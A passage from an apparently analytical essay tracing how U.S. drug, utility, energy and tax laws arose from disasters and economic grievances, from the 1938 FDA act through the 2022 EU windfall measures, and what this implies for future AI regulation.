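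Few people noticed the bill. By Cavers's count, the New York Times put it on the front page once in five years, and only because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers thinks publishers feared losing advertising revenue. But the affected trades followed every draft, and nearly every House member had some of them in the district. The episode fits Stigler's argument. Makers of packaged remedies wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a mislabeled product in several places at once. Apple growers, who sprayed their trees with lead arsenate, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on poison residues. The Federal Trade Commission, which already policed advertising, lobbied to keep the FDA out of that work, and its allies won a 190–70 House vote that killed the bill in June 1936. National women's organizations kept pressing for a new law. The Senate passed a new version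 in March 1937, but the House had still not acted on it that autumn.

By then doctors were curing streptococcal infections with a new drug, sulfanilamide. It had saved the president's son, according to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018). The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid version, and its chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes what followed. The company checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance and shipped it across the country as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. Almost the entire FDA field force of 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the 240 gallons and recovered all but about six. The FDA could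 legally seize it only because an elixir is supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. It could not have done so if Massengill had called the product a solution.

Cavers points out that the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, because none of them made a company prove a drug safe before selling it. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky then wrote that requirement, and the House put Chapman's version into the main bill. Roosevelt signed the bill on June 25, 1938.

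Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) examines the 1938 act because scholars so often explain regulation as a response to tragedy. In the usual story, a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and elected officials respond. This story competes with the theory that industries capture their regulators. The record of 1938 supports only part of the tragedy story. Cavers saw "seldom reason to doubt" that some law would pass, because the trades feared that defeating the bill outright would look like an admission that they could not afford regulation, so they fought for a weak law. On this account, the elixir deaths added the act's most important clause and perhaps brought forward its date. Ballentine also thinks the deaths hastened a bill whose main disputes were mostly over.

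Anger over the poisonings got reformers a rule against poisonous medicines but gave them little extra leverage over the rest of the bill. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress left the advertising of medicines to the Federal Trade Commission. On June 1 the House passed the main bill with the apple growers' court review clause still in it, although the secretary of agriculture had said he would rather keep the 1906 act. Negotiators from the two chambers then softened the clause.

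### Kefauver's inquiry into prices

The next major drug law began with an investigation of drug prices. Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly. He was concerned with "administered prices", which a few dominant firms set and hold steady even when demand falls. *A Faded Passion* (Scroop, 2007) traces the idea to New Deal economists and notes that several of Kefauver's staff had spent their careers in antitrust agencies. The staff had already investigated steel, cars and bread. Before the drug hearings opened in December 1959, they interviewed doctors, visited factories and compiled data on prices and profits. About 150 witnesses and their assistants appeared over the next ten months.

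The staff economist John Blair would compare a well-known drug's production cost with its price, then show that foreigners paid less for it. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) reports markups over cost of 1,891 percent for prednisone, a steroid, and 6,270 percent for reserpine, a tranquilizer. Sixteen tablets of any of several competing antibiotics cost $5.10 for almost a decade. *Administered Prices*, the subcommittee's report on the industry, also cited profits. Smith Kline & French, which had a net worth of $10.8 million at the start of 1949, earned $134.2 million after tax over the next eleven years. Production cost leaves out research, and the companies ran magazine advertisements about the risks they took to develop new drugs.

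The questions soon went beyond price, because senators could not judge whether a brand was worth its premium without asking how well it worked and what its maker had told doctors. Winton Rankin, a senior FDA official at the time of the hearings, said in an interview for the National Library of Medicine (1974) that the agency had known companies lied to doctors but had assumed doctors were too smart to believe them. The hearings convinced it otherwise. They also exposed the outside income of Henry Welch, an FDA scientist who edited medical magazines and had refused to tell his superiors what they paid him.

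Kefauver introduced S. 1552 in April 1961. Its boldest clause would have given a company exclusive rights to a new drug for three years, then required it to license the drug to competitors for an 8 percent royalty. With markups like prednisone's, a rival could have paid the royalty and still charged far less. A second clause targeted companies that altered a molecule slightly to get a new patent. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that a modified drug would have qualified only if its effect on patients was "significantly greater" than the original's. The bill also required proof that drugs worked, gave the FDA a role in policing drug advertisements, called for simple generic names and made manufacturers hold a federal licence.

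In the autumn of 1961 the bill still had an economic title, the Drug Industry Antitrust Act, which is also the title of the Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly's volume of hearings on the patent clauses, *Drug Industry Antitrust Act* (1961). The drug makers' association said the bill threatened the industry's existence in its present form. Companies presented it as a communist attack on free enterprise, and Parke-Davis asked employees and stockholders to write to their senators. Pharmacy journals warned of socialized medicine, according to *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*, from the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy.

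Opposition to requiring proof of efficacy came mainly from doctors. The American Medical Association, which drew much of its income from drug advertisements in its journal, argued that only physicians could decide whether a medicine worked. Some of the FDA's physicians also doubted that a government agency could make that judgment, but the agency's leaders recommended an efficacy rule over their objections. The *New England Journal of Medicine* supported most of the bill. The patent clauses had less support. The *New England Journal* asked why drug makers should live under different patent rules from everyone else, and the FDA, which had maintained for fifty years that prices were not its concern, considered the clauses "foreign" to its interests.

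Kefauver refused to drop any of the bill's provisions, and President Kennedy, who had won narrowly in 1960, did not want to spend political capital on it. In June 1962 health department officials and aides to senior members of the Judiciary Committee met without inviting Kefauver and agreed on a much weaker text. He denounced it on the Senate floor. By then the bill had lost its compulsory licences and its test for patents on modified drugs.

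### Thalidomide

On July 15, 1962, the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. A German company had introduced the sedative in the 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies distributed it in 46 countries, according to the review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. Thousands of babies were born with severe malformations. The American applicant, the William S. Merrell Company, had pressed Kelsey hard for approval. Congress had given the FDA new powers after the elixir disaster, and Kelsey used them to keep asking for better safety data until the company withdrew its application.

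The disaster happened mostly abroad, and the American law had worked, but people were frightened by how close the disaster had come and how much had depended on one official. The episode also exposed a gap in the law, which still let companies give doctors unapproved drugs for testing with little supervision, as Merrell had done with thalidomide. Kennedy now asked for a stronger bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Drug Industry Act of 1962* (1962), a report of August 21, brought further amendments, and the word "antitrust" no longer appeared in the title. The Senate passed the bill unanimously two days later.

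Kefauver tried once more on the Senate floor to add a provision to lower drug prices, but lost. The same day, every senator present voted for the safety bill, as a newspaper reported in *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*. Public anger at the drug industry was then near its peak, but it did not carry over to drug prices.

The final text passed the House 347–0 on October 4, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes, and Kennedy signed it on October 10. Companies now had to show through "adequate and well controlled investigations" that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA took over regulation of prescription-drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission, gained stronger powers to inspect factories, and could review drugs it had already approved. The law required manufacturers to follow good manufacturing practice rather than obtain licenses. The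 FDA's lawyer thought he could enforce this standard without putting a firm out of business. Companies later withdrew thousands of products that failed the effectiveness requirement.

It is odd that thalidomide helped pass the efficacy requirement, since the drug did work as a sedative. Rankin said that the episode had nothing to do with efficacy but was clearly what got the efficacy clause into law. One likely reason is that it damaged the opponents' best argument. The medical association had asked Congress to trust doctors' experience with a drug, and doctors all over the world had been prescribing thalidomide to pregnant women. The news from Germany did not weaken the case against compulsory licences, which rested on research incentives and free enterprise. The patent clauses had also been dropped before the story broke, so reviving them would have meant reopening a fight that Kefauver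 had already lost, while strengthening the safety clauses only meant adding to a bill already moving through Congress.

### Would the law have passed without the price inquiry?

Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) credited the act's passage to the national shock over thalidomide rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation. Scroop reports that the historian Meg Jacobs goes further and treats thalidomide as the break between an old consumer politics of prices and a new one of health and safety. Scroop agrees that the act is hard to imagine without thalidomide but disputes that it was such a break, because many of the act's provisions, including proof of efficacy and prompt reporting of side effects, were in S. 1552 long before July 1962.

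Rankin's testimony is the best evidence against Time's claim. He thought the amendments would not have passed in 1962 without Kefauver's hearings, and that Congress might have passed a weaker law late in the decade. He had little reason to flatter Kefauver, whose hearings had embarrassed his agency, the FDA. Its attitude at first had been to "humor the gentleman" until he went away. Nobody at the agency expected a bill to pass, but when Kefauver asked the commissioner what the FDA would like in one, the commissioner gave him a list, and some of it went into the bill.

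The health department had its own draft, in places broader than Kefauver's, so Congress could have had a bill to pass that summer without him. Rankin credits the department's lawyers with much of the final wording, but he also recalls a "considerable rush" to finish the administration's bill before Kefauver could get his through, which suggests that the inquiry hastened the draft. As in 1938, a disaster tends to produce the clause that would have prevented it, and the clause that thalidomide called for was about testing drugs on animals and controlling their experimental use. Congress might well have passed a short law on those subjects in 1962 without Kefauver, but it is much harder to see where the efficacy requirement, the advertising rules and the factory inspections would have come from.

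This makes the 1962 amendments the main historical case of a *converted* bill, though the conversion consisted largely of removing the economic provisions. The bill had included safety clauses from the start, partly because a drug that doesn't work also wastes the patient's money. The economic inquiry provided the bill, expert staff and evidence from 150 witnesses, and the disaster brought the votes to pass it. The law made medicines safer but did not lower their prices, which people had complained about in letters to Kefauver.

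Kefauver died on August 10, 1963. The next day the *New York Times* reported a federal agency's ruling that six companies had rigged antibiotic prices. Those prices had already begun to fall after the hearings, and that drop may be the inquiry's only direct effect on what patients paid. The new trials made drugs slower and more expensive to develop, and they used up years of patent life before a company could sell anything. A 1984 act made it easier for generic drugs to reach the market and lengthened patents to make up for the lost time. Wilkening notes the irony that Kefauver's amendments had led indirectly to longer patents. In 2019 another group of senators called in the chief executive of Merck and other companies. KFF Health News' *Talk About Déjà Vu* compared the agenda with the old transcripts and found the same subjects, including high prices, patent abuse and new drugs that were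 barely better than the old ones.

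## Inflation and energy price shocks, 1965–2022

Kefauver investigated high drug prices when most prices were steady. American consumer prices rose by 1 to 2 percent a year in the early 1960s. By 1970 they were rising by nearly 6 percent a year, and by 1980 by more than 13 percent. Over the same years Congress froze prices, capped oil prices, set fuel-efficiency standards for cars, deregulated air fares and taxed oil companies. Economic anger drove most of these measures, but it did not always lead to more regulation.

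### How inflation filled the hearing rooms

In most American states a private electric utility had a legal monopoly in its territory, and in return a state commission set its rates. The commission added up a past year's costs and let the company collect

$$R = r(B - D) + E + d + T,$$

where $B$ is what the company has invested, $D$ is the part it has already written off, and $r$ is the return its investors may earn. $E$ is operating costs such as fuel and wages, $d$ is the year's depreciation and $T$ is taxes. The formula comes from McDermott (2012), in *Cost of Service Regulation In the Investor-Owned Electric Utility Industry*, a history that the utilities' trade association published. Dividing $R$ by expected sales gives the price of a kilowatt-hour, which stays in force until somebody opens a new case.

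Suppose a commission sets the price of electricity at 2 cents a unit, and a bigger power plant then cuts the company's cost to 1.8 cents. The company can keep the 0.2 cents, and customers whose bills are not rising have no reason to object. If fuel prices instead push the cost up to 2.3 cents, the company loses money on every unit it sells and has to ask the commission for a higher price. The case may take six months to a year, so if costs keep rising, the new price is already too low when it takes effect.

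The economist Paul Joskow built a theory of regulatory change on this difference. His 1974 paper, *Inflation and Environmental Concern*, portrayed the commissions of the 1960s as passive. Joskow thought that regulators cared about the price on the bill. As long as it was not rising, they would not enforce the limit on a utility's profits, according to the summary in *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, a 1987 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Most economists had assumed that regulators cut a utility's prices whenever its profits exceeded a fair return.

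The evidence from the period mostly supports Joskow. McDermott reports that utilities earned fairly high returns before 1970, but regulators seldom called them in. Joskow (1975), in *Regulatory Activities by Government Agencies*, cites a study by Wallace Hendricks that tested three models of regulation against utilities' wage contracts. The contracts fitted a model in which regulators guaranteed a minimum return but set no maximum. Regulators did sometimes act out of public view, and several New York utilities cut their prices in the 1960s after quiet bargaining with the commission's staff.

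By the late 1960s utilities had used up most of the savings from building larger plants. Inflation then raised nearly every term in the formula. Higher interest rates raised $r$, higher construction costs raised $B$, and after 1973 higher fuel costs raised $E$. Sales growth, which had paid for much of the industry's expansion, fell from about 7 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. Utilities had to file for higher rates repeatedly. Each filing led to a public hearing with testimony and cross-examination, at a time when courts were requiring agencies to hear from more kinds of people. Farb, Jones and Duran (1979) wrote that companies' requests and consumer groups' efforts to hold prices down had put the commissions "increasingly in the limelight".

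Environmental groups at the hearings complained instead that utilities charged less per unit to customers who used more, which they argued encouraged pollution as well as consumption. *Problems in Electric Utility Rate Design* cites interveners including the Sierra Club and Students Hot on Conserving Kilowatts, which filed a joint brief in a Washington rate case in 1972. The Environmental Defense Fund intervened in a New York case two years later. New York's commission had already made Consolidated Edison raise its rates more steeply for large industrial users in 1971, according to *Inverted Power Rates*, an article in Resources, a Washington research institute's magazine. The article suggests this may have been the first rate decision influenced by environmental concern.

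The same pressure made regulators want to hold fewer hearings. Joskow noticed that agencies tried to replace open proceedings with formulas. The main example was the fuel adjustment clause, which raises the price automatically when fuel costs rise. Before the 1970s, many of these clauses covered only industrial customers. Regulators extended them to everyone, so the largest source of price increases no longer went through hearings. Critics objected that a company guaranteed a refund for its fuel had little reason to look for cheap fuel, and many commissions began auditing fuel purchases. State commissions had ordered 30 audits of utility management by 1975 and 69 by 1981.

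The price shock also brought the federal government into electricity regulation. The Cato Institute's *Electric Utility Regulation and National Energy Policy* described regulation before the embargo as "primarily a distributional affair" that Washington left to the states. In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, which required state commissions to consider a list of standards for fairer and less wasteful rates and to decide publicly whether to adopt them. The Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026 follows the same pattern.

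In Joskow's account, an economic shock gives people with other concerns a place to be heard. Inflation led to the rate cases, and environmentalists could use them to raise a complaint older than the oil embargo. Joskow also found that change was slow and often took a crisis. He thought that for part of the 1970s the commissions knew something was wrong but weren't quite sure what to do about it. The mechanism also requires an industry that must ask permission in public before raising its prices. AI companies don't need such permission, but the utilities that supply their data centers do.

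### From a general freeze to oil controls

The first national response to inflation was to forbid price increases. In August 1970 the Democratic Congress gave President Nixon the power to freeze wages and prices, which he had not asked for. On August 15, 1971, he used it to stop nearly all increases in prices, wages and rents for ninety days. Looser controls followed. Most lapsed in April 1974, but Congress had passed a separate law for oil in November 1973, a few weeks after Arab exporters began their embargo. Crude oil rose from $3 a barrel in September 1973 to $12 in January 1974, according to LibreTexts.

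The shock weakened some environmental and health protections. The same November, Congress approved a pipeline across Alaska and cut off most of the lawsuits environmental groups were using to stop it. In June 1974 it postponed limits on car exhaust and let the government order power plants to burn coal, which is dirtier than oil or gas. These are cases of *crowding out* in a broad sense, since Congress relaxed the protections because they seemed to hinder access to cheap energy, not because an economic bill displaced them from the calendar.

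### The 1975 energy act

By 1975 the oil controls had become complicated. The government held "old" oil, from wells already working in 1972, at $5.25 a barrel, and let "new" oil sell for about $14. Old oil made up about 60 percent of domestic output, so the average price was

$$0.6 \times 5.25 + 0.4 \times 14 = 8.75.$$

President Ford wanted to end the controls so that higher prices would encourage drilling and discourage waste, while Democrats in Congress wanted lower prices. The authority for the controls expired on August 31, and Ford and the congressional leaders agreed to extend it to November 15 while they bargained (Ford 1975, *Remarks Upon Signing the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act of 1975*).

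The U.S. Congress' *Energy Policy and Conservation Act*, agreed in December 1975, lowered the permitted average price of domestic crude oil to $7.66 a barrel. It let that average rise by up to 10 percent a year and scheduled the controls to end after forty months. With old oil still at $5.25, the price of new oil had to fall to about $11.30. Resources' *Petroleum Prices and the New Energy Act* pointed out that pump prices might barely move, because sellers could still pass on past cost increases they had saved up.

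The embargo began the push for the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, but an expired law and an approaching election led to its passage. In *Statement on the Energy Policy and Conservation Act*, Ford (1975) wrote that he signed partly because a veto would prolong the dispute through the election year. He discussed the price controls at length, mentioned oil storage and coal only in a list of measures, and left out the fuel economy standards, which outlasted the price controls by decades.

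These standards required each manufacturer's new cars to average 18 miles per gallon in 1978, 20 in 1980 and 27.5 in 1985, with fines for companies that fell short. Cry Wolf Project's *Energy Policy Conservation Act (CAFE standards)* describes the goal as doubling the fuel economy of new cars by 1985. Congress put the standards in the same law as the price ceilings because the ceilings kept oil cheap and gave people little reason to save it, so lawmakers who wanted to cut oil use without raising prices had to regulate cars. Earlier in the year, Congress had refused even a modest increase in the gasoline tax. A windfall profits tax, which would have let prices rise while the government took some of the gain, had also lost support in the House Ways and Means Committee.

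This is the main historical case of rules attached to an economic law, though fuel economy is not safety in the ordinary sense. The standards protected the country against another cutoff of foreign oil, which is a security harm, and nobody claimed they made cars safer to ride in. The strategic petroleum reserve, a government stockpile meant to hold three months of imports, fits the definition better. *Resources* described it as possibly the most important part of the act.

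The act also protected existing safety rules from the new goal. Pollution controls and safety equipment can make a car heavier or less efficient, so a manufacturer could ask for a lower mileage standard for 1978, 1979 or 1980 if federal rules requiring them had reduced its cars' fuel economy. The government would lower the standard by the amount of the loss, minus half a mile per gallon. Congress also required transport and energy agencies to estimate how their major decisions would affect energy use, but exempted decisions made under laws protecting public health or safety. But the act also extended by two years the government's power to order power plants to burn coal.

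Ford had begun the year with a plan to give carmakers later deadlines for cleaner exhaust in return for improving mileage by 40 percent by 1980. The act set binding fuel economy standards without that trade, and it barred states from setting their own.

### Air fares and the opposite remedy

Inflation had a very different effect on airlines, whose prices had been under federal regulation since 1938. The Civil Aeronautics Board set fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Because airlines could not compete on price, they competed with extra flights, meals, lounges and wider seats, and many planes flew half empty. Joskow's 1975 survey found that nearly all the economists who had studied the board thought it made flying much more expensive than necessary. They could point to flights within California, which the board did not control, where fares were lower and planes fuller than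 on federal routes of similar length.

Expert agreement had not been enough to bring about deregulation. In December 1975 Joskow wrote that there had been "considerably more talk than action." Regulation had not made the airlines especially rich, but they feared price wars and bankruptcies without it, and the regulators sympathized with them. But inflation was making air fares a political issue. The Civil Aeronautics Board had approved a series of increases after fuel prices jumped, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1975 that compared federally regulated fares with those in California. In 1977 President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the board. Kahn allowed discounts, and traffic grew.

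Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on October 24, 1978, the same day he announced an anti-inflation program on television. He then made Kahn his chief adviser on inflation. The act phased out control over routes and fares and closed the board at the end of 1984. Inflation was probably not the main cause of deregulation. The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), give more credit to economists' ideas and the politicians who adopted them than to public demand. Joskow's survey supports them in that the criticism was much older than the inflation. But inflation gave presidents of both parties a reason to care about the issue.

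Opponents warned that low-fare competition would make airlines cut corners on safety. Congress left safety regulation alone, which was easy because a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, had handled it since 1958. Congress could therefore abolish the price regulator without changing any safety rules.

### Taxing the companies that gained

After a second oil shock in 1979, Carter used the flexibility in the 1975 act to begin lifting the price controls on oil, and asked Congress to tax the companies that would profit. The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act became law in April 1980. Despite its name, it taxed the sale price of oil, not company profits. The government set a base price for each kind of oil and took 30 to 70 percent of the amount above it. On a barrel of old oil with a base price of $13 that sold for $30, the tax at the top rate was about $12. The act also included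 tax credits for energy conservation and help with poor households' fuel bills. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, the tax brought in much less than Congress had expected, and Congress repealed it in 1988.

The European Union had a similar idea when Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022. In European wholesale markets, the most expensive power plant needed in a given hour sets the price for all electricity sold. That was usually a gas plant, so when gas became very expensive, wind farms and nuclear plants earned the same high price while their own costs had hardly changed. The European Commission proposed an emergency measure on September 14, and the member governments adopted it as Regulation 2022/1854 on October 6. They could move so quickly because they used a treaty article for emergencies that did not require a vote in the European Parliament.

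The regulation capped the revenue of generators with low fuel costs at €180 per megawatt-hour. If the market price was €400, the state took the €220 above the cap and spent it on helping customers. The regulation also imposed a levy on oil, gas, coal and refining companies of at least 33 percent of any profit above 120 percent of their 2018 to 2021 average. A company that had averaged €100 million a year and then made €300 million owed at least €59 million. Governments also had to cut electricity use by 5 percent in peak hours.

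These measures were temporary. The revenue cap ran from December 2022 to June 2023, the levy covered profits from 2022, 2023 or both, and the Commission advised against extending the measures. The EU permanently reformed its electricity market in 2024 through the ordinary legislative procedure, with a vote by the Parliament.

Europe's shock also loosened some other rules. Governments brought conventional power plants back into service to improve energy security and affordability, according to MIT CEEPR's *CEEPR Newsletter 19 Autumn 2022* (2022). Germany had decided after the 2011 Fukushima accident to close its last nuclear plants by the end of 2022, but it delayed that safety law by three and a half months and closed them in April 2023.

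### What decides the direction

The laws that followed price shocks depended heavily on who was blamed and whether legislators could reach them. Legislators with angry voters could not reach the exporters who raised oil prices in 1973 or the Russian government in 2022, so their laws targeted companies within reach that had gained. European governments took extra revenue from wind farms without accusing them of causing the crisis. By contrast, a federal board made the rules that kept air fares high, and Congress could abolish it.

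Existing proposals also matter, as Kingdon's account would predict. Nixon could freeze prices overnight because Congress had passed the statute allowing it a year earlier. Congress deregulated the airlines three years after Kennedy's hearings, and the windfall tax of 1980 revived an idea that a House committee had dropped in 1975. The EU could write its regulation in weeks partly because Spain and Italy had already introduced levies.

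The third consideration is whether people blame existing rules for high prices. The oil controls are the best test, because opinion about them changed while the industry stayed the same. In 1975 the controls looked like protection from a cartel. During the 1979 shortages, drivers waited in long lines for gasoline, and economists said the controls made the lines longer. President Carter had already begun to phase them out, and President Reagan ended them in January 1981, eight months before they were due to expire. Hardly anyone blamed the fuel economy standards for the lines, and the standards stayed. The passenger car standard was still 27.5 miles per gallon in 2010. In July 2025 Congress left the standards in place but cut the fine for missing them to zero.

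## What the historical record supports

Historians who study a single law that passed look for the grievance that explains it and usually find one. Testing whether that grievance leads to regulation also requires looking at times and places where it existed and no law followed. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for inequality, the broadest economic grievance and the one behind much of the worry about AI wealth.

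### Inequality and the demand for government

The standard prediction comes from Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*. They describe a country whose government only taxes and redistributes. It takes a fraction $t$ of everyone's earnings and pays the money back in equal shares, so each person receives $t\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is average earnings. Anyone who earns less than the average gains. In practice a few very large incomes pull the average above the median, the income of the person in the middle, and under majority rule that person's vote decides the tax rate. Only the fact that people work less when taxes rise keeps the median voter from choosing a rate near 100 percent. The chosen rate satisfies

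$$\bar y + t\,\frac{d\bar y}{dt} = y_d,$$

where $y_d$ is what the deciding voter earns. The left side is what a slightly higher rate adds to that voter's payment, after allowing for lost work. The right side is what it adds to the voter's tax bill.

Suppose average earnings are \$100 with no tax and would fall in a straight line to \$40 at a tax rate of 100 percent. A median voter who earns 80 percent of the average would choose a tax rate of about 28 percent. If that voter's earnings fell to 70 percent of the average, the preferred rate would rise to about 38 percent. People who expect AI wealth to lead to an economic law reason similarly that if a few firms take most of the gains, those who lose out will have enough votes to pass one.

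The data fit the prediction poorly. In *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, Gouveia and Masia (1998) applied the model to American states from 1979 to 1991 and found little evidence for it. Bartels (2023) writes that inequality has had "remarkably little traction" as a political issue in the United States, even though conditions seemed right for a populist backlash.

Kelly and Enns (2010), in *Inequality and the Dynamics of Public Opinion*, tracked the country's policy mood, an index of how much Americans want government to do, from 1952 to 2006. When inequality rose, both rich and poor became more conservative, according to a university announcement, *UT professor finds economic inequality is self-reinforcing* (2010). Johnston and Newman (2016), in *Economic Inequality and U.S. Public Policy Mood Across Space and Time*, reran the analysis and concluded that the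 result did not survive corrections to the statistical model. When they compared places instead of years, they found slightly more support for redistribution where inequality was higher. By 2021 Kelly had moved partway toward their view, saying in the Niskanen Center's *Why Rising Inequality Doesn't Stimulate Political Action* (2021) that the public does not respond very consistently in either direction, except that some poorer people become less supportive of redistribution. The remaining dispute is over whether inequality slightly reduces or slightly increases support for government action, and neither effect would be enough to produce a major law.

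Durr (1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and found that when Americans expected the economy to get worse, policy mood, an index of attitudes to government as a whole, moved to the right. If that still holds, a recession blamed on AI could make voters less willing to support new government programs in general. They might still want to punish AI companies, since the index doesn't measure attitudes to specific industries.

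Hemel's *Taxation as Compensation* cites a Gallup poll in which 52 percent of Americans favored heavy taxes on the rich. Bonica, McCarty and colleagues (2013), in *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?*, offer five reasons why such opinions have so little effect. Both parties moved toward free-market ideas. Voters are richer on average than the population, because many poor people do not vote and many immigrants cannot. As incomes rose, fewer people looked to the government for insurance. The rich pay for campaigns and lobbying, and polarized institutions block legislation. Larcinese and Parmigiani (2026), in *Income Inequality and Campaign Contributions*, provide some evidence for the point about money. They found that the 1986 tax cut led people who had more left to spend to donate more to campaigns, and that the effect was larger for legislators who had voted for the cut.

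### What made governments tax the rich

Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in *Taxing the Rich*, collected the top income tax rates of 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Past inequality did not predict higher rates, though higher rates did predict lower inequality later. Giving all men the vote had no clear effect on rates, which is a second problem for Meltzer and Richard's view that poorer voters had made government grow. Mass mobilization for war raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. By Hemel's account of the book, the average top rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920 in countries that mobilized for the First World War, and from 10 to 17 percent in the others.

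They attribute this to ideas of fairness. People accept heavy taxes on the rich when the taxes make up for some other way the state has favored the rich, and a draft that sends mostly young and poor men to fight is a strong example. Canada's finance minister rejected an income tax as late as April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced the tax in July, while labor groups demanded a "conscription of wealth." In the British Parliament, such arguments grew from under 6 percent of the claims about tax fairness before the war to 62 percent during it.

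Hemel accepts the link between war and taxes on the rich but doubts the explanation. High rates lasted for decades after the soldiers came home, and the draft gave ordinary people bargaining power as well as a good argument, since governments needed them to fight. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, also stress power and conclude that mass war raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the resources to stop it. Hemel's point about power seems right, but both explanations fit a pattern that bears on AI. Slowly growing inequality did little by itself, and taxes rose after a sudden event, when people could point to a government decision that had made them sacrifice for someone else's benefit.

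### Why the Progressive Era turned to regulators

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) offer a different theory in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*. They argue that Americans moved from lawsuits to regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917 because large companies could bribe, intimidate or outlast the courts. Injured workers did badly in court. By one estimate they cite, families of workers killed on the job received eight months' pay on average, and about 40 percent received nothing.

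The argument depends on the size of the penalties. Suppose a guard costs a mill \$1,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. If the owner must pay after any accident, the payment has to exceed \$20,000 to make the guard worth buying, because $1{,}000/0.05 = 20{,}000$. If the owner pays only when the mill had no guard, the payment has to exceed \$10,000. If an inspector has a 50 percent chance of noticing the missing guard, the fine has to exceed \$2,000.

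If any owner can escape a penalty for \$50,000, by bribery or endless delay, an owner of one mill still buys the guard under all three systems. In the model the penalties grow with the firm, while the price of escape does not. For an owner of ten mills the two court penalties become \$200,000 and \$100,000, so escaping them is cheaper than paying, but the inspector's \$20,000 fine still works. For an owner of a hundred mills the inspector's fine is \$200,000, so escaping it is cheaper too.

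This theory does not favor either economic grievances or safety concerns as the driver of AI regulation. Overcharged farmers and injured brakemen lost in the same courts, and Congress gave both a commission. The theory also implies that a regulator suited to large firms may be too weak for giant ones. The paper acknowledges problems with the timing, because firms had grown large years and perhaps decades before the laws passed. It attributes the delay to politics, citing the anger of a growing number of voters, national magazines that could attack industry because they did not rely on local advertisers, and Theodore Roosevelt. So the theory can explain the form the laws took, but not when they passed without the help of politics.

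Other scholars question the theory's starting point. In *Law and the Social Control of American Capitalism*, Novak argues that reformers partly invented the picture of a pro-business judiciary blocking reform. *Institutional Economics and the Progressive Movement* (2020) traces the new regulation to economists and lawyers such as Richard Ely and John Commons. The steamboat laws fit the theory only in part. Congress relied mainly on lawsuits and prosecution in 1838 and then built a strong inspectorate in 1852, as the theory recommends, but it did so before the age of giant corporations.

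In *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, Mulligan and Shleifer tested the idea that large places can afford more rules because writing and enforcing a rule has a fixed cost. They measured the laws of 37 American states in kilobytes of text. A state with twice the population had about 24 percent more law, while the gap between high and low household incomes made no significant difference to the amount. Their reasoning also implies that a new rule costs less where an agency already exists to run it, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did for train safety.

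### Shocks that lead to rules

Few studies measure how price shocks affect regulation, and Joskow's account of the inflation-era rate hearings relies mostly on historical evidence. The statistical evidence on disasters is better. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compared American states that had just had a mass shooting with those that had not. Legislators in the affected states introduced about 15 percent more gun bills in the following year, but the effect on enacted laws depended on which party was in power. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled. Where Democrats were in control, the shootings had no significant effect on the laws enacted.

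Attention also depends on luck. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), by Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that the U.S. government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games or other big news. Sending relief is much easier than passing regulation, so the finding is only suggestive for AI.

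In *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (2010), Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in a state, people there searched less for "global warming" online and supported climate policy less. Some AI safety rules, like climate policy, impose costs now to prevent harm later, so job losses could weaken support for them too. But voters who blame AI for those losses may not see a rule on AI companies as a cost to themselves.

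### Twelve laws scored

The table applies the terms set out at the start to twelve American federal laws.

| Law | Opening cause | Passing event | Main content | Outcome for safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act, 1838 | Safety | *Moselle* explosion | Boiler safety | Were the law |
| Steamboat Act, 1852 | Safety | Run of explosions | Boiler safety | Were the law |
| Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | Distributional | *Wabash* ruling | Freight rates | Followed in 1893 |
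| Meat Inspection Act, 1891 | Distributional (disputed) | German refusal of American meat | Inspection | Attached |
| Safety Appliance Act, 1893 | Safety | Published casualty figures | Train safety | Were the law |
| Meat Inspection Act, 1906 | Safety | *The Jungle* and an official inquiry | Inspection | Were the law |
| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Safety (disputed) | Press exposés | Purity and labels | Were the law |
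| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Safety | Elixir deaths | Product safety | Were the law |
| Drug Amendments, 1962 | Distributional | Thalidomide | Safety and efficacy | Converted |
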